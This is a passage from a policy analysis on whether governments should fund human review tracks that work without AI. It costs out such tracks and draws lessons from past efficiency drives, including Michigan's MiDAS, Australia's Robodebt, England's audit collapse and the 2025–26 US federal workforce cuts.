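| Work that leaves with the 80 posts | −2,347 |
| Work that AI takes over in the rest of the team | −4,278 |
| Work left for people | 39,847 |
| New work added for people | +3,369 |
| Total after the redesign | 43,216 |
| Hours the remaining staff can work | 43,512 |

The last round of additions cut the smaller teams' spare time from 3,665 hours a week (8.4 percent of their capacity) to 296 (0.7 percent). In the exercise, spare time is there to be filled with useful work, and keeping people able to do the automated tasks by hand has no value. Nearly four in ten of the additions involve checking automated output or dealing with cases the automation can't handle. This work is human oversight of AI rather than unaided review, and Ledingham and colleagues suggest that AI could later take over some of the checking too.

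These teams could probably handle most of their old work if the AI failed. If the staff dropped all the new work and returned to the old, they would have 43,512 hours for 46,472 hours of work, a shortfall of 6.4 percent. Much of the new work would lapse anyway, because there would be no AI output to check. This supports the efficiency case, since staff who are fully occupied in normal times can still serve as a reserve, and an office doesn't have to pay people to sit idle.

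But that reassurance depends on the cut being small and on staff still knowing how to do the old work. An office that shrinks from 100 officers to 60 would be 40 percent short of the staff it once had for that work. The redesign also removes 13.6 percent of junior posts while increasing senior posts by 1.5 percent, and the researchers warn that losing junior posts may erode the experience needed to oversee AI. They also assume that work passes between people without loss of productivity, and they ignore the effort of coordination.

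This is also not a forecast. Each team had one run of one model, the material came from job adverts, and no manager checked the results. The researchers excluded 26 of the original 106 teams because the remaining work either nearly filled the smaller team already or didn't fit it cleanly. They call the lost post a device for comparison and do not recommend cutting it.

Hiring may already be moving in this direction. From the second year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the civil service advertised fewer jobs in occupations more exposed to AI. In that year, occupations one standard deviation more exposed had about 10 percent fewer adverts relative to the earlier period. The study has no data on where departments adopted AI, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. But 74 percent of the people who left the civil service in 2026 resigned or retired, so the number of reviewers could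 fall through attrition alone.

### When twelve reviewers pay for themselves

A budget officer can test a proposed track of unaided reviewers with a short calculation. The figures here are assumed. Twelve reviewers cost $2.4 million a year, including overheads. If the office's AI fails for three months, the office faces 200 serious errors and catches 110 more of them with the track than without it. Each serious error costs $50,000, so the track would save 110 × $50,000 = $5.5 million in such a failure.

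If there is at most one failure a year, the track pays for itself when

yearly chance of failure × $5.5 million > $2.4 million,

which means a chance above 44 percent. If the reviewers' routine work recovers half their cost, the office needs to justify only $1.2 million, and the threshold falls to 22 percent. These are demanding conditions. With one such failure every ten years, the office would spend $24 million to save $5.5 million.

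The result is very sensitive to the harm that each error does:

| Harm per serious error | Saved in one failure | Yearly chance needed | Chance needed if half the cost is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1.1m | Never pays | Never pays |
| $20,000 | $2.2m | Never pays | 55% |
| $50,000 | $5.5m | 44% | 22% |
| $100,000 | $11m | 22% | 11% |
| $250,000 | $27.5m | 9% | 4% |
| $1,000,000 | $110m | 2% | 1% |

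If each error costs less than about $22,000, the full-cost track loses money even if the AI fails every year. An office that mostly makes small, correctable overpayments should probably not keep twelve reviewers for emergencies. If each error costs $1 million, as a wrongly approved medical device or a missed safety defect might, the track pays for itself even if the AI fails only once in forty years.

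The 110 errors need as much scrutiny as the price, because the track's benefit is only the errors that the next best arrangement would miss. If a second AI supplier could take over and catch 70 of them, the reviewers would catch only 40 more, worth $2 million, which is less than the track's full cost even with a failure every year. Delay is also a cost. If the track holds up 2,000 good claims a year and each delay does $100 of harm, its cost rises by $200,000 and the threshold rises from 44 to 47 percent.

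A three-month failure looks pessimistic, because neither of the 2026 interruptions to Anthropic's models lasted more than about a month. If errors build up evenly, the track would catch about 37 extra errors in a one-month failure. At $50,000 an error, that is worth $1.8 million, which is less than the track's annual cost. At that value, the evidence from outages alone supports the efficiency case.

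The argument that spare capacity is waste can fail once the reviewers work on live cases. If each reviewer finds two serious errors a year that the tool missed, or 24 in total, they recover $1.2 million, half their cost. At four each they recover all of it, and the office gets its protection against outages at no net cost. So a budget officer should ask how many serious errors the reviewers found last year, and whether anyone would have found them otherwise. If the agency can't answer, its claim to the money is weak.

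### What the calculation leaves out

An expected-cost test multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. It can go wrong because an agency may count only the costs in its own accounts, and the people who bear the other costs have no vote on its budget. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the agency $5,000 to correct and costs the claimant $45,000 because the family loses its home. If the agency counts only its own share, avoiding 110 errors saves $550,000, and the track costs more than it saves at any probability. If the agency also counts the family's loss, the threshold returns to 44 percent.

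Even a full count in dollars treats harms as interchangeable. It gives the same weight to a certain loss of $5.5 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $550 million. A large government can reasonably accept that for financial losses, since it can spread them over many taxpayers and years. It can't do the same for a death or a wrongful deportation to danger, because no later payment can undo the harm. A legislature may decide to pay more than the expected loss to avoid such outcomes. It should then specify which decisions this covers, so that the same reasoning isn't used to protect every duplicate check.

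These omissions do not always favor the track. People stuck in a backlog are outsiders too, and waiting can do them lasting damage. The $2.4 million might pay for twelve child-protection workers, who could prevent irreversible harm this year with much greater certainty. A fair comparison has to count the same kinds of harm on both sides.

The chance of failure is also largely a guess, because governments haven't used these tools long enough to have a reliable record of long failures. Given that uncertainty, it matters which mistake is easier to correct. An office that keeps a track it doesn't need loses $2.4 million and can close the track the following year. But if it closes a track it needed, it may have to recruit and train new reviewers after the people who could have taught them have left.

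## What earlier efficiency drives did to human checks

An office that removes a check may not learn for years whether the check was needed. The US workforce cuts of 2025 are too recent to show these effects. But governments have cut staff and removed checks many times before, and in some cases auditors or official inquiries later worked out what went wrong.

### Who loses when budgets shrink

In *Organizational Decline and Cutback Management* (1978), the political scientist Charles Levine opened up the study of "cutback management", which means running an organization while its resources and activity shrink. He saw a conflict between sharing cuts fairly and making them where they do least harm. An equal percentage cut for every unit is quick to decide and easy to defend, but it takes the same share from a unit that barely copes as from one with people to spare. A hiring freeze spares everyone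 who already has a job, but the skills the office loses then depend on who happens to leave.

Both methods are hard on a small review team. In *More on Cutback Management* (1979), Levine pointed out that some units work only as wholes, so managers cannot cut them a little at a time. Suppose a ten-person AI-free review track needs at least eight people to handle its cases, train newcomers and cover absences. Three successive cuts of 10 percent leave it with 7.3 posts (10 × 0.9³), too few to function, although the office can truthfully report that it has kept nearly three-quarters of the track's posts.

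Targeted cuts can spare a review team or abolish it. Levine (1979) explains why people who analyze and check tend to do badly when agencies make cuts. The best of them find jobs elsewhere, a hiring freeze stops the agency from replacing them, and managers then cut the rest to protect staff who serve the public directly. Cutting reviewers is also less likely to draw complaints. Claimants notice a longer queue and parents notice a closed school, but hardly anyone knows that a second reviewer would have caught the mistake in their file.

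However, staff without a clientele aren't always cut first. In *Cutback Management in Public Bureaucracies*, Dunsire and Hood (1989) compared popular theories with what happened to the British civil service from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and found that manual workers bore much of the loss. Office staff, including those who checked other people's work, fared better than a simple theory of clienteles would predict.

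Whetten (1979), in *Organizational Decline*, gave four reasons why organizations decline: atrophy, vulnerability, loss of legitimacy and "environmental entropy", in which their surroundings become less able to support them. Loss of legitimacy is particularly dangerous for a check, because people can stop believing in it while it still works. But the research is thin for such a common problem. Bozeman, in *Hard lessons from hard times*, asked why decline had remained a major subject in general management research but not in public administration. Rubin, in *Downsizing*, quoted a study that found nobody had rigorously tested how downsizing affects an organization's effectiveness, and questioned the assumption that what is good for business is good for government.

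Elected politicians have their own reason to neglect standby capacity. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's vote by about half a percentage point on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

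The $15 figure doesn't apply to review staff, and the study didn't test how voters respond to them. But the incentive is similar. A minister can announce compensation for people a faulty system has harmed, and can't easily point to the people a working check protected. Some of this may be open to change. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reported on a later study suggesting that people oppose this spending because they lack information about its advantages, rather than because they lack experience with disasters. If so, an agency could win some support by publishing the errors its reviewers catch, although people who approve of a policy don't necessarily base their vote on it.

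### The American drive against "control" staff

In 1993 President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead the National Performance Review, a six-month study of how the federal government could work better and cost less. By the review's count, around 700,000 federal employees, or about one in three, managed, controlled, checked up on or audited others. They included supervisors, personnel and budget specialists, procurement officers, accountants and auditors. The review proposed to cut 252,000 posts, mainly from this group, and promised that all its reforms together would save $108 billion over five years. Congress raised the target to 272,900 posts the following year.

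The idea had some merit, because several layers of approval for a small purchase can cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Gore's team also wanted managers to answer for results instead of following procedures. But the government met its overall target for job cuts more easily than it changed the mix of jobs. GAO reported in 1996 that most of the reductions had come from the Defense Department and that control posts had not been cut much faster than others. Agencies had relied heavily on buyouts of up to $25,000, and the people willing to take a buyout may be the ones an office most needs to keep.

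The damage is easiest to trace in defense contracting, where officials check that the government gets what it pays for. In 2000 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department's acquisition workforce had halved, from 460,516 in 1990 to 230,556 in 1999. The value of the department's purchases had fallen by only about 3 percent, and the number of purchasing actions had risen by about 12 percent. Some of the contracting organizations the inspector general examined reported less scrutiny of purchases, backlogs in closing contracts, and extra spending on outside technical support.

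The warning came seven years after the Gore review, and fixing the problem took longer. In 2007, after investigators uncovered contract fraud at an Army base in Kuwait, a commission led by the former defense official Jacques Gansler found that the Army had too few trained contracting staff. It recommended almost 2,000 more posts for the Army and the agency that oversees defense contracts. Two years later, the defense secretary, Robert Gates, announced plans to add 20,000 acquisition posts across the department by 2015.

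The Gore review was only partly to blame. The defense cuts began before 1993, as the Cold War ended, and Congress ordered further cuts. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then greatly increased the work. No official total separates the cost of rebuilding from the cost of new wartime demand, so nobody can compare the cost of rebuilding with the $108 billion. Still, the main problem in this case was a shortage of people. The contracting rules required checks that the remaining staff didn't have time to make.

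### Software in place of officers

The drives in Michigan and Australia went wrong differently. Both governments replaced officers' inquiries about a person's income with an automated calculation, and both calculations had the same flaw.

Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. A computer that has only the yearly total of $26,000 spreads it evenly, at $1,000 a fortnight, and so calculates $13,000 of undeclared income during the period on benefits. An officer who looks at the payslips can see that the worker earned all the money before claiming benefits.

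Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system took the earnings employers had reported for a three-month quarter and spread them over the weeks. The agency cut about a third of its staff at around the same time. The state expected MiDAS, which replaced an aging mainframe, to do more with fewer people, though a precise figure for the promised saving is hard to find. The news site Bridge Michigan reported that the state had designed the system to find fraud without human oversight. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

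The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after nearly two years. A first review, which the Associated Press (2017) reported, found an error rate of 93 percent in determinations made by the computer. The completed review later in 2017 covered all the fraud findings from the period:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
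| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The second row suggests that adding a person would not have solved the problem. Findings that involved people were wrong about half as often, but a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud in 44 percent of cases is still dreadful. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure how much the people helped. These employees also weren't doing unaided review, because they worked under the same agency's rules on cases that MiDAS had already flagged.

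Michigan refunded around $21 million and, according to Bridge Michigan, spent another $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. It also awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. At the end of 2023, ten years after MiDAS launched, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the replacement as yet to come.

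In the meantime the agency had made the opposite mistake during the pandemic, when it removed fraud controls from MiDAS and hired in a hurry to handle a surge in claims. Bridge Michigan linked its sloppy hiring to $8.5 billion in improper payments. Auditors also found that the agency had not run required background checks on 80 percent of the employees they sampled. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that auditors later found programming errors in the fraud software had also led the agency to undercalculate penalties at least half the time, and that it may have failed to assess another $840 million.

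Australia applied the averaging method on a larger scale. Before 2015, officers at its human services department investigated around 20,000 mismatches a year between benefit and tax records, and they could require employers to supply payslips. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the department sent people a notice of the mismatch and left them to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't, the department averaged their yearly income and could raise a debt. At the peak it sent about 20,000 notices a week. The 2015 budget included expected savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years, and later budgets raised the expected total to nearly A$4.8 billion.

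By January 2017, a few months after the scheme's full launch, newspapers were carrying many accounts of false debts. The national ombudsman criticized the scheme's fairness that April. But the government kept using averaged income to calculate debts until November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income alone had no legal basis. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

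The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023. The scheme was meant to save billions, but the commission put its actual savings at about A$406 million and its costs at about A$971 million, a net loss of around A$565 million. The commission also heard evidence that linked the scheme to suicides. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

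Australia had removed a human check, but the main fault was the averaging rule. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging wasn't consistent with the law. Officers who followed the same rule by hand would have raised the same false debts, though far more slowly, at 20,000 cases a year instead of 20,000 a week. Officers with the power to obtain payslips would have kept finding people who owed nothing. Even a small sample of cases decided in the old way could have exposed the error before the department sent hundreds of thousands of notices, but someone senior would have had to act on it. When frontline staff did raise concerns about Robodebt, their superiors carried on with the scheme.

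### England closes its public auditor

The Audit Commission, a public body set up in 1983, appointed the auditors of English councils, police authorities, and many health bodies. Its own auditors did 70 percent of the main audits by value. Ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish the Commission. They moved its in-house work to private firms in 2012, and it closed in 2015.

In 2012, ministers promised local bodies a 40 percent cut in audit fees for five years and put the total public saving over that period at £650 million (Parallel Parliament, 2012). The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Local Audit Impact Assessment* (2014) estimated the saving at £1.35 billion over ten years. It argued that the Audit Commission had little incentive to keep its costs down, made councils pay for studies they hadn't requested, and duplicated the regulation of company auditors. The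 department acknowledged that the Commission's in-house audit practice was "well-respected" but saw no compelling reason to keep it in the public sector. It expected no significant costs beyond those it had given a monetary value.

For several years, critics of abolition had little evidence for their case. Many of the Commission's auditors had moved to the firms that took over the work, and 97 percent of local bodies still published audited accounts on time for 2015-16. That share then collapsed. The National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023) gives the figures up to 2021-22, Eichler's *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (2026) gives the next, and a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (2026), gives the last.

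| Financial year | Audited accounts published by the deadline |
|---|---|
| 2015-16 | 97% |
| 2019-20 | 45% |
| 2020-21 | 9% |
| 2021-22 | 12% |
| 2022-23 | 1% |
| 2024-25 | 91% |

The deadlines moved several times, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the new dates don't explain a fall from 97 percent to 1 percent. The backlog peaked at almost 1,000 audits, according to *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional institute.

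The last row measures only timeliness, so it overstates how far local audit has recovered. The government cleared the backlog by setting "backstop" dates, by which auditors had to issue an opinion whether or not they had finished the audit. Where they lacked evidence, they issued a disclaimed opinion, meaning they couldn't say whether the accounts were right. About 45 percent of local bodies received one for 2024-25, and ICAEW counted 188 in all.

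The damage also spread beyond councils to the Treasury's combined accounts for more than 10,000 public bodies. The National Audit Office first refused to give an opinion on these accounts for 2022-23, and blamed the backlog in English councils. Dunton (2026) reported in *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts* that the office refused for the third year running in June 2026. Only 5 percent of English local authorities had submitted audited accounts on time.

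Abolition may not have caused all of this, since the National Audit Office found several causes, some of them before the pandemic. Its *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) reported that fees had fallen while the demands on auditors grew. Councils' finance teams and the audit firms were both short of experienced staff, local audit had become an unattractive career, and regulators wanted more work on each audit. The government had also shortened the timetable, starting in 2017-18. A parliamentary committee warned of a "missing generation" of auditors, since most of the partners qualified to lead these audits were over 50. The number of qualified partners rose from 98 to 99 between spring 2021 and the 2023 report.

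That missing generation is consistent with the delay between the cut and the collapse. Firms could rely for a while on staff whom others had trained. When those staff moved on or retired, there were too few people to replace them, and a new audit partner takes many years to train.

Scotland and Wales went through the same pandemic as England but kept substantial public control of local audit. The University of Sheffield's *Audit costs for English councils more than tripled from 2022/23 to 2023/24* reported that 68 percent of English council audits for 2022-23 were still outstanding in June 2024, compared with 12 percent in Scotland and 9 percent in Wales. In Northern Ireland, all 11 councils received unqualified opinions for 2024-25, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Local Government Auditor’s Report 2026*. The comparison is rough because these systems are much smaller than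 England's, and the Sheffield researchers campaign for more public auditing. But the gap is so wide that it is hard to blame the English collapse on the pandemic alone.

The low audit fees didn't last either. When the firms' contracts came up for renewal in 2022, Public Sector Audit Appointments, the company that appoints auditors for most councils, recorded a 151 percent increase in total fees in its *2023/24 audit fee scale*. It expected the yearly bill to rise from £50 million to £125 million, The MJ reported. The extra £75 million a year exceeds the £50 million a year that the Audit Commission had expected local bodies to save in fees, although inflation accounts for part of the difference and the earlier figure also covered health bodies. The promised £1.35 billion also included savings from ending inspections and other work, so higher fees don't show that the whole reform lost money.

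Rebuilding assurance after a disclaimed opinion is a separate expense, because auditors have to establish balances that nobody has properly checked, sometimes for several years. The UK government's *Audit build-back grant 2024 to 2025* put the net cost at 132 percent of a body's normal yearly fee after one disclaimed opinion and 185 percent after three or more. A council with a £300,000 fee and three disclaimed opinions would therefore need another £555,000. The government set aside up to £49 million for these grants, on top of £60 million it had already pledged for financial reporting and audit costs.

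On December 1, 2026, eleven years after the Audit Commission closed, England gained a new public body to oversee local audit, the Local Audit Office. Eichler reported that it will appoint auditors and set their standards, taking on its full duties in stages until April 2027. Its chair, Bill Butler, had told members of Parliament in June that the system had left "intensive care" but remained in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*).

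The UK government has promised to learn from the "bloated Audit Commission", and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026) proposes lighter reporting requirements and a stronger audit market. Ministers may be right that the Commission did too much, but the government could have ended the Commission's inspections and studies and still kept the main public employer of local auditors.

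### Staff, rules or software

The four cases don't all support the same remedy. The loss of trained people caused much of the harm in American defense contracting and in English audit, and a minimum staffing level might have limited it. In Australia the rule was unlawful, and a larger staff ordered to apply it would still have caused harm, though more slowly. Michigan had a bad rule, software that enforced it, and too few people to notice the problem. An AI-free review track would have helped in Australia and Michigan only if its reviewers had been free to go back to the payslips and reject the result the rule produced.

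Some of the harm also took much longer to appear. Robodebt's victims complained within months because each of them received a demand for money. Nobody is notified when a council's accounts go unaudited or an official fails to question a contractor's invoice, so those problems became clear only after years, when many of the people who knew the work had left. An early lack of complaints about the 2025 cuts would therefore suggest that few people had received wrongful demands, but it would not show that fraud was being caught or spending checked.

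This history is biased toward failures, because governments investigate disasters but hold no inquiry when a useless check is removed without trouble. The Gore review's many smaller simplifications, for example, have attracted far less attention than the decline in contracting staff. The four well-documented failures therefore can't show how often such cuts go wrong.

The US government removed duplicate audits of its grants without visible damage. Federal agencies used to audit their grants separately, so a city with money from six agencies could face six sets of auditors, some of them examining the same payroll. The Single Audit Act of 1984 replaced most of these audits with one audit of the whole organization for any state or local government that received at least $100,000 a year in federal aid. The Act targeted duplication and was not part of a general drive to cut posts. Ten years later,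 GAO found that it had helped improve financial management in state and local government.

In 1996 Congress went further and adopted a $300,000 threshold for the audit requirement. GAO had calculated that this would exempt thousands of smaller governments while the remaining audits still covered about 95 percent of the federal money going to local governments. The remaining audits also needed oversight. In 2007 a federal study of a sample of them found only about half acceptable, although those covered more than 90 percent of the money in the sample.

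What made this cut safer was that Congress knew beforehand how much the remaining check would cover.

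## How the US workforce cuts of 2025 and 2026 reached review staff

President Trump ordered the far larger cuts of 2025 on February 11, when he signed Executive Order 14210, *Implementing the President’s “Department of Government Efficiency” Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025). He told agency heads to prepare for large-scale reductions in force and called for a plan to limit each agency to one hire for every four employees who left. He did not ask agencies to estimate what their remaining checks would cover. The order contains nothing about AI or casework, but an AI-free review track would have done badly under its tests for choosing what to cut.

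### How an AI-free review track would have scored

The order required agencies to prioritize offices for reductions in force (RIFs) if their functions were "not mandated by statute or other law". Agencies also had to prioritize cutting employees who did such work and whom they would normally send home during a government shutdown. Agency heads had 30 days to list the laws that required their agency, or parts of it, to exist, and to discuss whether to eliminate or merge the agency or any of its parts.

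On February 26 the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, followed with a memo on planning the cuts. They told agencies to merge duplicate areas, automate routine tasks and read statutes narrowly.

Suppose a benefits agency has a team of ten officers who decide claims without its AI tool, and no law mentions the team. The table shows how the tests apply to it.

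| Test | Result for the ten officers |
|---|---|
| Does a law require the work? | Partly: the agency must decide claims, but it need not decide any of them without AI |
| Would the officers work through a shutdown? | Perhaps, if they decide live claims; probably not, if they only train or recheck closed files |
| Does the work duplicate other work? | Yes, if they recheck decisions; less clearly, if nobody else handles their claims |
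| Could the agency automate it? | Yes, because it already owns the tool |
| Would a narrow reading of the law protect it? | No |
| Does an exemption apply? | Only in some fields |

Under a narrow reading, the law would not protect the officers' work. They decide some of the claims that the agency must decide, but the agency could legally decide those claims with the tool instead. Officers who handle live claims every day would be in a better position than officers who wait for an outage, because closing their team would at least reduce the number of claims decided each week.

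The exemptions might have saved some tracks. The limits on hiring and the instructions on RIFs did not cover functions related to public safety, immigration enforcement or law enforcement. Agency heads could also exempt any position they considered necessary for national security, homeland security or public safety, and the director of OPM could exempt others. The order's definition of law enforcement includes detecting and investigating any violation of law, so an agency could argue that officers who look for benefit fraud qualify. It would struggle to make the same case for officers who look for people the tool has wrongly refused. The definition of immigration enforcement also leaves out helping people apply for immigration benefits. The exemptions thus favored checks for wrongdoing by the public over checks for the government's own mistakes, although an AI tool can miss both.

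A law that named the team would have improved its score but would not have made the team safe from cuts, since the Department of Homeland Security moved to close three oversight offices that Congress had created.

Even a team that escaped a reduction in force would have had trouble replacing people who left. Agencies had to direct new career hires to their "highest-need areas" and consult a team lead from the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting initiative. If the team lead thought a vacancy should not be filled, it stayed empty unless the agency head decided otherwise. A manager would have had to explain why a post that duplicated the work of a functioning tool was among the agency's highest needs.

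### Few people left through a RIF

These tests directly determined what happened to very few employees. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) covers 22 major agencies, whose combined staff fell by 11.3 percent, from about 2.27 million in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026. Over that period 377,722 people left, or 17.6 percent of the average workforce. Only 6,331 of them left through a RIF, nearly all at the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, and State.

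| How people left | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other retirements and resignations | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other terminations and removals | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement because of a RIF or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Termination during a probationary or trial period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| RIF | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Everything else, including transfers and deaths | 13,487 | 3.6% |

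Under the government-wide deferred resignation offer, employees who agreed to resign or retire by September 30, 2025, could stop work early and keep their salary and benefits until they left. Some agencies also made similar offers.

Not all of these departures were free choices. An employee who expects a RIF may accept an offer to leave before the notice arrives, and GAO's categories don't separate these employees from those who would have left anyway. Still, the figures suggest that restricting RIFs is not enough to protect a review team. Federal judges paused RIFs more than once in 2025, and Congress barred them for some weeks in a spending law, but agencies kept shrinking because employees could still resign.

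Agencies had some control over who took the offer. They approved about 144,000 people in the first half of 2025, and about 129,000 eventually left under it. Some of the others changed their minds, and in other cases the agency withdrew its approval to avoid a critical vacancy. A manager could have used that power to keep the last few officers who could decide cases without a tool, if somebody had identified them beforehand.

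Agencies also differed in how many leavers they replaced. Overall, the 22 agencies made about one hire for every three departures, a higher ratio than the one in the order. But the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs made 43 percent of those hires. The other 20 agencies hired almost exactly one person for every four who left. The Social Security Administration, which decides claims for retirement and disability benefits, hired 91 people while 8,146 left, or about one for every 90.

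Under these conditions, a review track can disappear through a series of reasonable decisions. An experienced officer accepts the resignation offer. The agency gives its one permitted hire to the telephone line, where callers are waiting. A supervisor moves two of the remaining officers to a backlog. The track then has no one left to do the work, although nobody has abolished it and the contingency plan may still list it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar reassignment at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where managers moved many of the research unit's AI specialists to other tasks because so many of their colleagues had left.

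The people who leave may also be the hardest to replace. GAO (2026) found that OPM itself lost 35 percent of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026. Of those who left, 57 percent had at least 11 years of service, and the number of employees aged 60 or over fell by almost half. OPM also lost 41 percent of its employees under 30, many of whom it might have trained as replacements.

OPM's own casework suffered too. Its Retirement Services office administers pensions for former federal employees, and 2025 brought a historic surge of retirements. OPM said it had expanded the team in response, but GAO found that the office still shrank by 16 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. An efficiency drive can therefore add to a review office's work while reducing its staff.

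### Forty reviewers after three years

GAO's figures give a rough idea of how fast an unprotected track would shrink. Suppose an agency starts with 40 officers who can review cases without AI, loses 17.6 percent of them each year, and replaces one in four of those who leave. The team then shrinks by 13.2 percent a year (17.6 × 0.75), to about 35 officers after one year, 30 after two and 26 after three.

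About seven officers leave in the first year. If each had the same 1.7 percent chance of leaving through a RIF as other federal leavers in 2025, the chance that at least one of the seven did so would be about one in nine, so an auditor who looked only for abolished posts would probably find none.

The figure of 26 also overstates the team's strength, because only about 22 of the original 40 officers would still be there (40 × 0.824³ = 22.4) and the other four would be newcomers. If the agency had trained the newcomers only on the tool, only the 22 original officers could work without it. If the track needs 30 officers to function, it fails during the third year.

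The result depends on how many people leave and how many the agency replaces:

| Assumption | Officers after three years |
|---|---|
| 17.6% leave each year, one in four replaced | 26 |
| 17.6% leave, one in three replaced (the 2025 average) | 28 |
| 17.6% leave, nobody replaced | 22 |
| 15.1% leave, one in 90 replaced (Social Security in 2025) | 25 |
| 8.8% leave, one in four replaced | 33 |

The last row may be closer to an ordinary period of restraint. The deferred resignation offer made 2025 an exceptional year, and GAO's totals include temporary employees, whose jobs are meant to end. But even at half the departure rate, the team loses nearly a fifth of its officers in three years. The limits on hiring also lasted longer than the resignation offer. The hiring freeze that began in January 2025 had no end date when GAO reported in June 2026.

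The hiring ratio applied to each agency as a whole, so an agency could obey it and still give a particular team no replacements. The outcome in the third row is therefore realistic for a track that managers consider a low priority.

Averages are also a poor guide to losses in a small team. If each member of a ten-person team independently has a 17.6 percent chance of leaving in a year, there is about an 8 percent chance, or one in twelve, that four or more will leave. The risk is greater if several members are close to retirement or if one departure encourages others.

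### Whether watchdogs shrank faster than their departments

Levine's decades-old work on cutbacks suggests that people who check others' work will fare badly when agencies shrink. Outsiders can test this by counting the staff and reports of each Cabinet department's inspector general. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes a more effective federal government, found in *Oversight diminished* (2026) that the average Cabinet inspector general's office had 19 percent fewer staff at the end of May 2026 than in December 2024.

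That is a much larger fall than the 11.3 percent in GAO's report, but the two figures are calculated differently. The Partnership averaged the offices' percentages, so a small office counts as much as a large one. GAO's total gives the most weight to the biggest employers, and two of them, Defense and Veterans Affairs, cut a relatively small share of their staff. If every Cabinet department in GAO's figures counts equally, the average decline is 18 percent, almost the same as for the watchdogs.

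| Department | Inspector general's staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Department's staff, December 2024 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −26% |
| Education | −28% | −46% |
| Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | −25% | −31% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −18% |

At Education and HUD, the watchdog lost a smaller share of its staff than the department did. These are two of the three named departments, which had the deepest watchdog cuts and so should offer the best evidence that efficiency drives hit oversight first. The watchdog figures also cover almost five more months than the department figures. If the departments kept shrinking during those months, the table understates their losses, and the real gap at Education and HUD is wider than it appears.

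Treasury shows the opposite pattern, but the later end date may explain some of its five-point difference. The comparison is also imperfect because much of Treasury's decline was at the IRS, which has a separate inspector general for tax administration.

The results at OPM were similarly mixed. Merit System Accountability and Compliance, the office that checks whether agencies follow the rules on hiring and promotion, lost 41 percent of its full-time posts between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. The director's office grew by 79 percent over the same period, though by only 23 posts. But the technology and workforce policy offices lost larger shares than the oversight office, at 49 and 45 percent.

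These figures fit a broad and fairly indiscriminate reduction in which watchdogs lost about as much as everyone else, and do not support the claim that the government cut oversight first. The cuts to watchdogs are still a problem, because the amount of auditing a department needs depends on its programs and spending as well as its staff. A department that pays out the same grants with half as many employees may well make more mistakes.

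At several departments, the watchdogs' output fell by a larger percentage than their staffing. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, Cabinet inspectors general issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year from 2020 to 2024. At Education, audit reports fell by 66 percent, although the office had lost only 28 percent of its staff. Investigative reports fell by 55 percent at Treasury, 54 percent at Education and 59 percent at HUD, roughly twice the percentage drop in staffing.

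According to the Partnership, this happened because most investigations are discretionary. A short-staffed office keeps doing the work it is required to do and drops the rest. The same could happen to unaided review if an agency treats it as optional, and losing a quarter of the staff could then halve the number of reviews.

A government shutdown may explain part of the fall. It took up 43 of the 182 days in the half-year from October 2025 to March 2026, so an office that closed for the whole shutdown would have lost almost a quarter of the period. Report counts are also a crude measure, since a single report can cover one building or an entire department. Despite the overall fall, two Cabinet watchdogs issued more audits than before. Counts from later half-years without a long shutdown will give a better idea of the lasting loss.

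In the second half of fiscal year 2024, the four offices whose reporting later fell most credited their investigations with 200 arrests, 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered. Nobody can say how much of this the government has since lost, because there is no record of what investigations that never started would have found.

### Efficiency and politics

President Trump fired 11 of 13 Cabinet inspectors general and, according to the Partnership, installed successors with political ties to him. His administration also sought to cut the offices' budgets. An efficiency drive cannot explain all of this. Dismissing an inspector general saves almost nothing if the government still has to pay a successor, so the firings must have had another purpose. The president's critics see an attack on independent scrutiny, though his supporters can reply that presidents are entitled to choose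 officials they trust.

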